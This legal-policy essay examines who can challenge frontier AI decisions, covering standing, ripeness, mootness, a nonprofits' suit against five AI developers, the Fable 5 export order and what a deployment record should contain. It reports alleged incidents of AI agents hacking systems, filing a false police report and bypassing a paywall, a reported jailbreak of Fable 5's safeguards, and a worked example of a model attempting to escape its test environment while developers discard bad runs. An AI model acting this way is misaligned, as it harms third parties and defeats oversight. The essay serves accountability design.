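The group would have standing only in the left-hand column, even though the expected harm to members is no smaller in the right-hand column and death is worse than a treatable cancer. This seems to measure the wrong thing for a reviewer concerned with public safety. The Washington appeals court came close to a better measure in Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman (1996), a case about forest fires. It said that a more drastic injury needs a smaller increase in probability for standing. But in Public Citizen v. NHTSA (2007), about tyre-pressure warnings in cars, the court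 required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. The disaster in the table would not meet the second requirement.

Even the cancer argument is less secure than it was in 2006. In Summers v. Earth Island Institute (2009), the Supreme Court required an organisation to identify at least one member who would be harmed, even though it had hundreds of thousands of members and some of them were statistically likely to be. A group worried about AI would therefore do better to find a member whose computer system an AI agent has already attacked than to rely on a statistical estimate of harm.

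AI executives have given much higher probabilities than 1 in 200,000. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. A judge who accepted that number would find it hard to call the risk insubstantial. But Amodei was talking about the future of AI in general, so a challenger would still have to connect the danger to a particular company's decision and show when it was likely to occur.

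### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits took a different approach by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

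According to Nagle's *Just the Docs*, the suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices, and lets a plaintiff use violations of other laws to show that a practice is unlawful. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the nonprofits object to: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control.

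The groups argue that these practices amount to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health, safety or property. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they also invoke California's policies to promote safe frontier AI and protect computers from unauthorised access. To answer the defence that nobody told the AI to cause harm, they cite a California law that bars a developer from blaming a system's autonomy.

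Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the break-in at Hugging Face and alleges many other incidents. According to the complaint, AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The complaint quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger, including Amodei's 25% figure, and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

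Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, says the order the nonprofits seek would require the companies to stop developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced one on the day of filing. It would also bar them from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. He finds the evidence of safety failures substantial but the case for this order much weaker, because the complaint tends to treat a developer's incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. Regulators allow aircraft to fly even though engineers can't predict everything about them.

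The important allegation for standing is that the groups have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms threatened by the companies' models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, describes this claim. Hayes, in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*, quotes the phrase "near-daily crises". In federal court, the mifepristone decision would be a direct obstacle to this argument.

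Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. The companies may make arguments similar to OpenAI's in the Hawaii case. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports that OpenAI said nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that a court could not resolve such policy questions without balancing society's competing interests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written in August that AI would benefit humanity as earlier technologies had, and that concentrating power in the name of safety was itself a problem.

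### Why diverted resources may count in California

Article III does not bind state courts, but California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. The four groups did not buy a defective model, so their case probably depends on whether staff time counts as lost property.

In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), California's Supreme Court held that an organisation has standing to sue if it spends resources responding to an unfair practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had. Money or time spent bringing or preparing the lawsuit does not count. The association, which represents doctors, alleged that the health insurer Aetna was punishing doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours looking into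 the policy and advising members.

The nonprofits could fit this rule well. If Public Citizen took staff off a planned campaign to help people affected by rogue agents, it has something close to the association's 200 hours. The Alliance for Secure AI was already working on AI danger, which helps it show that its mission was threatened, although the companies may say that its spending was part of its normal work. Heat Initiative does spend resources on protecting children from today's chatbots, but that spending has little to do with a freeze on more capable models. One plaintiff with standing should be enough for the case to proceed.

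The companies have a better argument than the Aetna decision alone suggests. When Californians added the injury requirement in 2004, the ballot measure referred to injury under the federal Constitution, and the Aetna court drew on federal decisions that followed Havens. A year after Aetna, the US Supreme Court narrowed Havens. The companies could therefore ask California's judges to narrow Aetna in the same way. The judges could reply that they are interpreting a California statute, and that the insurer's conduct towards doctors gave the association more to do than campaign. It is hard to predict which argument would win, and a lot may depend on how closely the groups' spending resembles practical help rather than advocacy.

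A move to federal court would change the test. Defendants can transfer, or "remove", a state case that could have started in federal court, but these defendants would have trouble finding a ground for removal. The complaint relies on state law, and a company can't remove a case merely because the parties are from different states if any defendant is based in the state where the plaintiffs sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. They would need to show that the claim actually depends on federal law, or that they acted under a federal officer's direction.

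If the companies moved the case to federal court, the groups' diverted resources would probably no longer be enough for standing. But a federal judge who finds no standing in a removed case must normally send it back to state court rather than dismiss it. The companies might therefore win the argument about standing and be back in San Francisco Superior Court some months later. Hunt's case could not be sent back, because he had filed it in federal court himself. When he cited Hawaii's more generous state decisions, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii replied that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test.

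### Who could sue for the public

An attorney general is the most obvious substitute for a missing plaintiff. California's attorney general could bring the nonprofits' claim without having lost any money, and Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI in state courts. State lawyers can demand documents and don't depend on donations. But they are politicians or political appointees with many other cases, and usually nobody can make them sue. In federal court, governments must show an injury too. *State of Hawaiʻi Prevails*, from the Office of the Governor of Hawaiʻi, describes an April 2026 decision dismissing the federal government's attempt to block the state's lawsuit against oil companies. The judge agreed that the feared effects on the federal government were hypothetical.

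A legislature could instead let any person sue. Lujan limits this in federal court. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" enforce it, but the Court held that Congress could not waive the requirement of a personal injury. One way around this limit is to give people a legal right to information. In FEC v. Akins (1998), voters had standing because election law entitled them to information about a lobbying group's finances, even though millions of others lacked the same information. An AI statute could similarly require developers to publish safety tests and let people sue when they do not. This would get the tests published but would not stop a release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is already suing four federal agencies because they have disclosed almost nothing about how they test frontier models, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be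 using AI safety*.

Congress could also let a citizen sue on the government's behalf for a share of any penalty, as whistleblowers do when a contractor defrauds the government. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 2000 because the government was assigning part of its own claim. Such suits would work against a developer that broke a federal safety rule, but they would be less useful before a release, when there may be no penalty to share.

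A funded public advocate would solve more of the problem. California's Public Advocates Office represents electricity, gas and water customers. It employs engineers and economists, receives confidential information from the utilities, and argues for low rates and safe service before the state commission that regulates them. An AI advocate could have its own testers, clearance to see classified results and a right to contest every major release. The secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has used a smaller version since 2015, calling on outside lawyers with security clearance when only the government would otherwise appear.

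It is less obvious whom an AI advocate would represent. Electricity customers mostly want lower bills, but the public includes both people who rely on a model at work and people who want it switched off. The simplest solution is probably to give the advocate a narrower task, such as presenting the best case against a release while the developer argues for it. To hear more than one view, the utility commission can also order utilities to pay the reasonable costs of outside groups that contributed substantially to a decision. This would suit an AI board too, if a group could receive some of the money before it had to hire experts.

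### Who counts as a party

A right to take part in an agency's proceeding is useful only if it leads to a right of appeal. In NRC v. Texas (2025), Texas and a nearby landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, objected to a licence the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had granted a company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The law allows a "party aggrieved" by such a licence to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Texas had sent comments to the commission but had never asked to join the licensing proceeding. Fasken had asked to join and been refused. The Supreme Court decided six to three that neither was a party, so neither could challenge the licence.

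Texas lost because it had written letters when the law required it to intervene, though nobody doubted that it had a serious interest in nuclear waste on its own territory. Fasken's position was in a way worse, because the commission itself had refused to let it join. Fasken could challenge that refusal separately, and it did so unsuccessfully.

Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, the company requests the hearing and is the natural party to it. If Congress wanted an independent evaluator, a state or a public advocate to be able to appeal when the Secretary of Commerce withdrew a halt, it would need to expressly make them parties, because inviting them to comment would not be enough. In federal court, they would also need an injury of their own. A state or a business that an AI system had attacked might have one, but a campaign group probably would not.

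### The European Union's version of the problem

In the European Union, the company to which the Commission addresses a decision can always challenge it. Anyone else must usually show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The Court of Justice defined individual concern in Plaumann v Commission (1963). Germany had asked to lower its customs duty on clementines from outside the Community, the Commission had refused, and Plaumann, a German importer, sued. The court said that a decision must affect the challenger because of attributes peculiar to them or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Anyone could start importing clementines at any time, so Plaumann could not challenge the refusal.

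In the Carvalho case, which ended in 2021, families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak and that global warming was already harming them. The court held that being affected, even in different ways, did not make them individually concerned, so they could not sue. This test is almost perverse for shared dangers, because the more people a decision harms, the harder it is for any of them to sue. If the Commission decided that a frontier model needed no restriction, a worried citizen would almost certainly fail the same test. An easier test applies to some general EU rules, but a decision about one company's model is unlikely to qualify.

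People who can't sue can still complain to public bodies. Any EU citizen or resident can ask the European Ombudsman to investigate poor administration by the Commission, without showing a personal stake, though the Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. The AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national supervisory authority. A business that builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model can complain directly to the AI Office. The Act also lets approved consumer organisations ask national courts to stop breaches that may harm consumers collectively. This could be hard to use against the developer of a general-purpose model, because only the Commission can enforce the rules on those models.

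EU environmental law has a more promising model. An environmental group that has existed for more than two years can ask an EU institution to reconsider a decision that may break environmental law, and can take the institution's reply to court. Since 2023, ordinary people have been able to do the same if they show a sufficient public interest and have support from 4,000 people in at least five member states. The EU could extend this right to decisions about frontier models without changing the Plaumann test for other decisions.

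### Screening out obstruction

Developers could fairly object that if anyone may bring a challenge, anyone could delay a product worth billions. California had a similar problem. Until 2004, anyone could sue under its Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. One law firm sued large numbers of car repair shops and other small businesses, often over trivial violations, and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars. Voters responded by requiring plaintiffs to show that they were injured and lost money, which the four nonprofits now have to do. With frontier AI, the more likely abuser is a competitor that funds a complaint a week before a rival's launch.

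English courts grant standing generously and screen out weak cases early. Someone challenging an official decision needs only a "sufficient interest", but a judge must find the case arguable before it goes ahead. In 1994 the High Court let the World Development Movement, a campaign group, bring what became a successful challenge to British aid for a dam in Malaysia, partly because no one else was likely to bring one. In the mifepristone case, the US Supreme Court treated the lack of any other challenger as irrelevant. An AI board that also screened cases early could safely take it into account, as the English court did.

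California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, uses other filters. It lets anyone sue a business after giving the authorities 60 days' notice. Anyone alleging a missing warning must also certify that a qualified expert has reviewed the facts. Businesses still complain about a steady stream of suits aimed at settlements, so these conditions evidently don't deter everyone. Sixty days would also be too long for AI, because OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra in seven weeks. A board might give the developer five days to answer, require complainants to disclose who is paying them, and combine complaints that raise the same point.

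Each filter will also keep out some good complaints. A rule that the loser pays the winner's costs deters a small charity more than a rival developer. A requirement for expert evidence at the outset may be harder to meet for AI than for nuclear power. Objectors before the nuclear commission must state a specific fault and support it with facts or expert opinion before they get a hearing, but they can have an expert search the long public safety reports that reactor applicants file. An AI developer may publish only a summary of its tests. An AI board could start by requiring the complainant to identify a particular claim in the system card and a reason to doubt it, and ask for an expert's report only after the complainant, or a public advocate with clearance, had seen the underlying results.

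## Deciding when a challenge can be heard

A challenger with standing can still come to court too early or too late. American courts dismiss early challenges as unripe and late ones as moot. With frontier models, the time between the two may be only a few weeks. Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued over the Fable 5 order on 23 June 2026, and the government withdrew the order a week later, before any judge had ruled on it.

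### When a dispute is ready to decide

The usual American test comes from Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner (1967). Congress had required prescription-drug labels to show a medicine's generic name, and the Food and Drug Administration decided that this name had to appear every time the brand name did. Drug companies sued before the agency had enforced the rule against anyone. The Supreme Court asked whether the issues were fit for a court to decide and how much hardship the parties would suffer from waiting. It found the issues fit because the agency's decision was final and the only question was what the statute meant. Waiting would have been hard on the companies, which had to replace their labels and advertisements at great expense or risk prosecution.

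On the same day, in Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner, the Court told cosmetics makers to wait before challenging a rule that let inspectors see their factories and formulas. The Court first wanted to know when and why the agency would order an inspection, and a company that refused one risked only a suspension that it could quickly challenge.

A developer facing a new statute often resembles the drug companies. In xAI v. Bonta, xAI did as they had and challenged a California disclosure law before the state had enforced it. People who fear a model usually look more like the environmentalists in Ohio Forestry Association v. Sierra Club (1998). The US Forest Service had adopted a plan that allowed logging on 126,000 acres of an Ohio forest, but before anyone could cut a tree, the service had to choose a site, study the effects and hear objections. The Supreme Court unanimously postponed review.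 It reasoned that waiting would not hurt the Sierra Club much, because the group could sue over a particular site later. An early ruling might also interfere with the service's efforts to improve the plan, and judges would understand the dispute better once it concerned a specific site.

By contrast, the Court noted that a person injured by an agency's failure to do a legally required environmental study can complain at once, because that claim "can never get riper". So if a statute required an outside evaluation before internal use of a model, someone with standing could sue as soon as the developer skipped the evaluation, regardless of what the model later did.

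In Ohio Forestry, the Sierra Club could wait to sue because the law guaranteed another decision, with notice, before any logging. Frontier AI often comes with no such guarantee. If a developer can move a model from training to internal use without telling anyone, a court that postpones review may never get another opportunity to hear the challenge.

### Five moments for review

| Moment | What a reviewer would know | What a ruling could still prevent | Cost of ruling too early | Cost of ruling too late |
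|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned size and purpose; results from earlier models | Nearly everything, including theft of the finished model | Blocks a model that might have been safe | The model exists and others can steal it |
| Before internal use | Test results | Damage through company systems | Judges unfinished safeguards | Harm that outsiders may never hear about |
| Before limited release | How staff used it; some outside tests | Misuse by customers | Keeps useful tools from the first customers | Customers come to depend on it |
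| Before general release | How the first customers used it | Misuse on a large scale | Costs the developer much of its lead | Many more people exposed |
| After an incident | What went wrong, at least in part | A repetition | Blames the wrong cause | More victims; lost evidence |

A challenge before training would probably fail both parts of the Abbott test, unless it raised a purely legal question such as whether a training run needs a permit. Nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and a training plan, like the forest plan, gives no one the right to use it. Training itself carries some danger, because a model can act while it is still learning. But a company can stop partway, as OpenAI did in September 2026, so a reviewer can usually wait for the first test results.

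The earliest a full review makes sense is at internal use. By then there is a model to test and a decision to examine, and the model is about to get access to real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a review that started at public release would have missed the danger. But outsiders can't challenge a decision they haven't heard of, and they seldom know when internal use begins.

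By the time of a limited release, a reviewer has better evidence and few people are exposed. Hardship is more difficult to judge, because delaying a release can increase danger as well as reduce it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A delay would have given them less time to find and repair flaws in their software.

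A challenger has a strong hardship argument for a ruling before a general release if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work. Anyone can copy published weights, and no court can get them back. The argument is weaker if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still switch it off. Waiting for more tests does not guarantee certainty. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the government and others spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. The government still restricted the model three days after its release.

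Fitness for review is rarely a problem after an incident, but the developer may patch or withdraw the model before the hearing and then argue that the case is moot.

### The Fable 5 order, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. HSF Kramer report a 90-minute deadline, but Anthropic's public statements do not mention one and describe the order as taking effect immediately.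 Either way, Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department does not publish such letters. Customers therefore had only Anthropic's description of the letter until Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

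The public argument was about how serious a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around the safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that much weaker models, including Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack that Amazon's researchers had obtained.

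Legion, which makes drafting software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a company can't recover the competitive position it loses while its competitors keep advancing. Anthropic did not join the suit.

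On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He wrote that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He removed the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated 30 June, which is quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by 7 July, according to Sawicki (2026) in Law360.

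Contrary to this sequence, News Anyway reported soon after Legion sued that Fable 5 had returned the week before with nationality checks. Anthropic's announcement and Lutnick's letters contradict that report, and The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) described both models as still offline on 24 June.

### What Legion argued, and what export law left it

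Legion's suit was ripe from the start because the order was in force, much of the dispute was about what statutes meant, and the company had already lost a product it was paying for. The difficulty for Legion was the type of law the government had used.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises Legion's claims that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the usual basis for sanctions) and violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

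Anthropic's best argument was probably that using a model over the internet is not an export, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The regulations treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. The same regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could answer that rivals copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal framework, but he also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls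 to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls don't cover it.

Legion also argued that the emergency powers statute bars controls on "informational materials". That prohibition is fairly clear, but Lutnick's letter cited the export statute, which doesn't contain one.

Under ordinary administrative law, a judge could have asked whether the department had explained the order and whether its evidence supported it. These were probably the order's weakest points. The order applied to every foreign national, but the regulation Lutnick relied on was about military intelligence users from a few countries. Members of Congress asked about consultation with other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee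 that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public consultation, hearings and judicial review. A challenger can still raise constitutional claims, or argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers. In Changji Esquel v. Raimondo (2022), a Chinese textile company made the second argument after the department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. Judge Katsas, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, required the company to show that the department had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it failed to do so. In NRC v. Texas, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

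Legion may have had the better reading of "release", but that isn't enough under that test. Moloney (2025) points out in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that agencies relying on broad terms such as "national security" face more lawsuits since the Supreme Court stopped deferring to their interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Because of the exemption, this change would have helped Legion much less than someone challenging an ordinary regulation. Legion could have avoided the exemption by claiming that the government had acted without a fair hearing, but Anthropic had a stronger claim of that kind because it received the order.

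Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress has gone a long way towards allowing agencies to do this through export controls.

### Could the case have survived?

After 30 June a judge had no order left to set aside. A claim for damages could have kept the case from becoming moot, but the federal government is immune from most such claims. If Legion had continued its case, it would have needed one of two exceptions to mootness.

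Under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, a defendant can't end a case just by stopping what it was doing. It has to show that the conduct is not reasonably likely to start again. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), Yonas Fikre, an American, sued after the government put him on the No Fly List. He alleged that FBI agents had offered to remove him if he informed on members of his mosque. The government took him off the list during the case and said it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held that the case was not moot, because the government had not ruled out listing him again if he did similar things in future.

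Lutnick's withdrawal left a similar gap because it included no promise about future models. It was based on the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government could have answered that the facts had changed. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it had promised the government earlier access to new models. Those changes make a second order against Fable 5 unlikely, but not an order against the next Anthropic model that Legion wants to use. Voluntary cessation would plausibly have applied if the judge had seen the dispute as one about the department's claimed power over model access.

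Judges can disagree about whether to believe an official assurance. In June 2026 the Trump administration said it had dropped plans for a $1.8 billion fund for people it considered victims of political prosecutions. One judge thought a suit over the fund was probably obsolete, but he wanted to know why officials would not withdraw the plan in writing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Declines Action on ‘Weaponization’ Fund While Warning DOJ* (2026). Two days later another judge rejected the same assurances and blocked the fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rejects DOJ Assurance ‘Weaponization’ Fund Is Defunct* (2026). The Fable 5 withdrawal was at least formal and in writing, which would have helped the government.

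The other exception is for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end too soon for a court to review it fully, and the same challenger must reasonably expect to face it again. Legion would easily have met the first condition because the controls lasted 18 days. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short for full review, and the government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint.

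The second condition is harder to meet. Legion would have had to show that it, and not just some AI customer, would probably lose a model to another order on the same legal theory. Its dependence on Anthropic supports that claim, as does the department's refusal to concede error. But Commerce had used the power on an AI model only once, and Anthropic's new arrangements with the government were meant to avoid a repeat. This exception looks weaker for Legion than voluntary cessation, where the government would have had to prove that repetition was unlikely.

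Neither exception helps once the challenger gives up, and Legion had little reason to keep paying lawyers after it got its model back. Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling but also the most to lose from a fight. HSF Kramer advise other companies to consider its approach, since negotiation may bring faster results than litigation. That is probably sound advice for each company, but if they all take it, the government can keep using the same theory without a court ever testing it. Londoño calls the government's informal process "essentially undisputable", which is a slight overstatement, because Legion did dispute the order.

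### Designing a better timetable

A legislature could require developers to notify a review body before they use a model internally or release it. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must similarly file a confidential notice with the government and usually wait 30 days. Notice would give challengers the guaranteed later opportunity that the Supreme Court relied on in Ohio Forestry. But a month is a long time for a product that may be out of date within a few months, and the wait would also delay models that fix dangerous flaws. A period of perhaps ten days, only for models clearly more capable than the developer's last reviewed one, would reduce both problems. It would still miss problems discovered after launch.

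Notice is useless if nobody is ready to object, so a law could instead make review automatic at defined stages, as China does. According to an article in Lawfare, every public-facing generative AI service in China must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before deployment, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Automatic review could become a formality, however. All 700 models are unlikely to have received close attention, and a developer can later use its approval as evidence that the model was safe. A check before public deployment also comes too late if a model causes harm inside the company before release.

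It may be better to have fewer reviews and choose the triggers carefully. Access is an easier trigger for an outsider to verify than a capability threshold, because the developer runs most of the capability tests and decides when to run them. A full review could start when a developer is about to connect a new model to its internal systems or the internet, and another when it plans to publish the weights. Before a general release, the reviewer would look only at what had changed, and a serious incident would reopen the matter. Developers would have an incentive to describe a new model as an update to an old one, so the reviewer would need the power to reject that label.

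A court can decide some legal questions without having a particular model before it. For example, it could have decided years ago whether remote access is an export. Canada's reference procedure, in which governments put legal questions to judges, suits such questions well. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada advised on whether Quebec could secede unilaterally. Quebec's government refused to take part, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue the case for secession. This partly answers the American concern that judges need two opposed sides. The court can also decline a question, as it did with part of a 2004 reference on same-sex marriage. In practice, Canadian governments treat the answers as binding.

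References are a poor way to settle facts, however, and whoever drafts the question can shape the answer. A government could ask whether it may restrict "dangerous models" without asking whether Fable 5 was one. References can also be slow. Saskatchewan referred the federal carbon price to its appeal court in 2018, and the Supreme Court gave the final answer in 2021. A review board with a 60-day limit could answer narrow legal questions faster. In the United States, the board would have to be an agency or a state court.

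The simplest answer to Legion's problem is to let the reviewer rule after a restriction has ended. English courts can already do this in public law cases if there is a good reason, such as a question of statutory interpretation that is likely to come up again. The power would also cover the FRONTIER Act's 45-day halts, which could otherwise end before anyone reviews them. The reviewer would need a record to examine. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress require written determinations and strict time limits for any emergency restriction on a model.

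Officials could reasonably object that such a power discourages compromise. An agency may be willing to lift an order early partly because doing so ends the lawsuit. If it expects a ruling anyway, it may prefer to keep the order in place and defend it. The developer may also want the dispute to end. A board could reduce this problem by taking only questions likely to recur and letting the developer stay out of the case. It would then need someone else to argue the challenger's side, such as a public advocate or, as in the Quebec case, an appointed lawyer.

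## Building the record

A review body usually looks at a decision weeks or months later. By then everyone knows how it turned out, and the people who made it have had time to think of better reasons. American courts deal with this by judging an official decision on its record, including the reasons the official gave at the time.

### Reasons and evidence from the time

In SEC v. Chenery (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its shares while reorganising it. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, because it believed that earlier court decisions forbade such dealings. The Supreme Court thought the commission had misread the decisions. The commission argued that its experience of the industry justified the order anyway, but the Court would not uphold an order on a ground the commission had not relied on when issuing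 it. The commission then reached the same result, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971) was about a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed the Secretary of Transportation to fund the road only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative, and he approved it without giving reasons. In court, the government relied on sworn statements that officials had written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalisations and sent the case back for review based on everything the Secretary had before him when he decided. The Court said a judge could question officials if the record didn't explain the decision. But if officials had given formal reasons at the time, the challenger would need strong evidence of bad faith before a judge could question them.

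Camp v. Pitts (1973) concerned a federal official who had refused to approve a new bank in a South Carolina town, giving only a brief letter that said the town didn't need one. An appeals court ordered a fresh trial of the question, but the Supreme Court held that the judge should work from the record that already existed. If the letter was too short to follow, the judge could ask the official to explain the decision. If the reasons didn't hold up, the official had to decide again.

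Judging a decision only on the information available when it was made helps both decision-makers and challengers. Suppose an agency approves a model after thorough tests, and a user then discovers a way to make it write a computer worm. The discovery doesn't make the approval unreasonable, because nobody knew of the method at the time. But an agency that approved a model without any tests can't defend itself by pointing out that nothing went wrong.

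In a civil trial against a company, the parties create the record instead, by demanding each other's documents, questioning witnesses under oath and hiring experts, who may run new tests on the model. If the four nonprofits' suit in San Francisco reaches that stage, they can ask five developers for internal emails and test logs that no member of the public has seen. This process uncovers more than a record compiled by the defendant, but it can take years. A company may also have lawfully deleted the logs already, because its general duty to preserve evidence begins only when it can foresee a lawsuit. A board that reviewed company decisions could borrow from both systems by making the developer compile a record when it decides and questioning whoever signed the record if something is missing.

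### What a deployment record should contain

| Item | Dispute it settles | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and safeguards | Whether testers examined the model that users got | Results give only a product name |
| Test plans and raw results | Whether the developer changed the test or the pass mark after seeing scores | Percentages without the tasks or the number of attempts |
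| Effort to draw out capabilities | Whether a low score means the model can't do something or the testers didn't try hard | No account of hours, tools or budget; outsiders soon get higher scores |
| Failed and discarded runs | Whether the developer kept only the good results | Gaps in the numbering of runs |
| Safety case | How the evidence leads to the conclusion | Test scores followed directly by "safe enough" |
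| Internal dissent | Whether leadership knew of objections | Unanimous minutes for a difficult decision; former staff remember it differently |
| Independent evaluators' reports | Whether anyone outside the company agreed | The developer quotes a report that nobody else can read |
| Incidents | Whether the developer could have foreseen a harm | Victims or journalists describe events missing from the log |
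| Alternatives considered | Whether a narrower release or restriction would have been enough | A bare statement that there were none |
| Signed reasons | Who decided, and why | Reasons with no name, or with a date after the decision |

The record needs to identify the version by more than its name because a model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, the filters around it and the tools it can use, all of which a developer can change without retraining the model. Raw results would resolve discrepancies like the two different failure rates that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol within two days.

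Discarded runs are easy to leave out and can change the picture completely. Suppose a model tries to escape its test environment in 5% of runs, independently each time. A batch of 20 runs has a 0.95^20 ≈ 36% chance of containing no attempt. If the developer runs five batches, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.36)^5 ≈ 0.89,

or about 89%, and it could report that batch alone. The chance that all 100 runs are clean is only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A reviewer who sees every run will almost certainly learn of the problem. The developer may have had a good reason to discard some of them, such as a broken test environment, but then the record should give that reason.

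Dissent is harder to record. American agencies usually leave internal deliberations out of the record, on the theory that staff speak more freely if no judge will read what they said. Engineers who expect their objections to appear in a lawsuit might stop writing them down. A reasonable compromise would be to record each serious objection and leadership's answer to it, without the objector's name.

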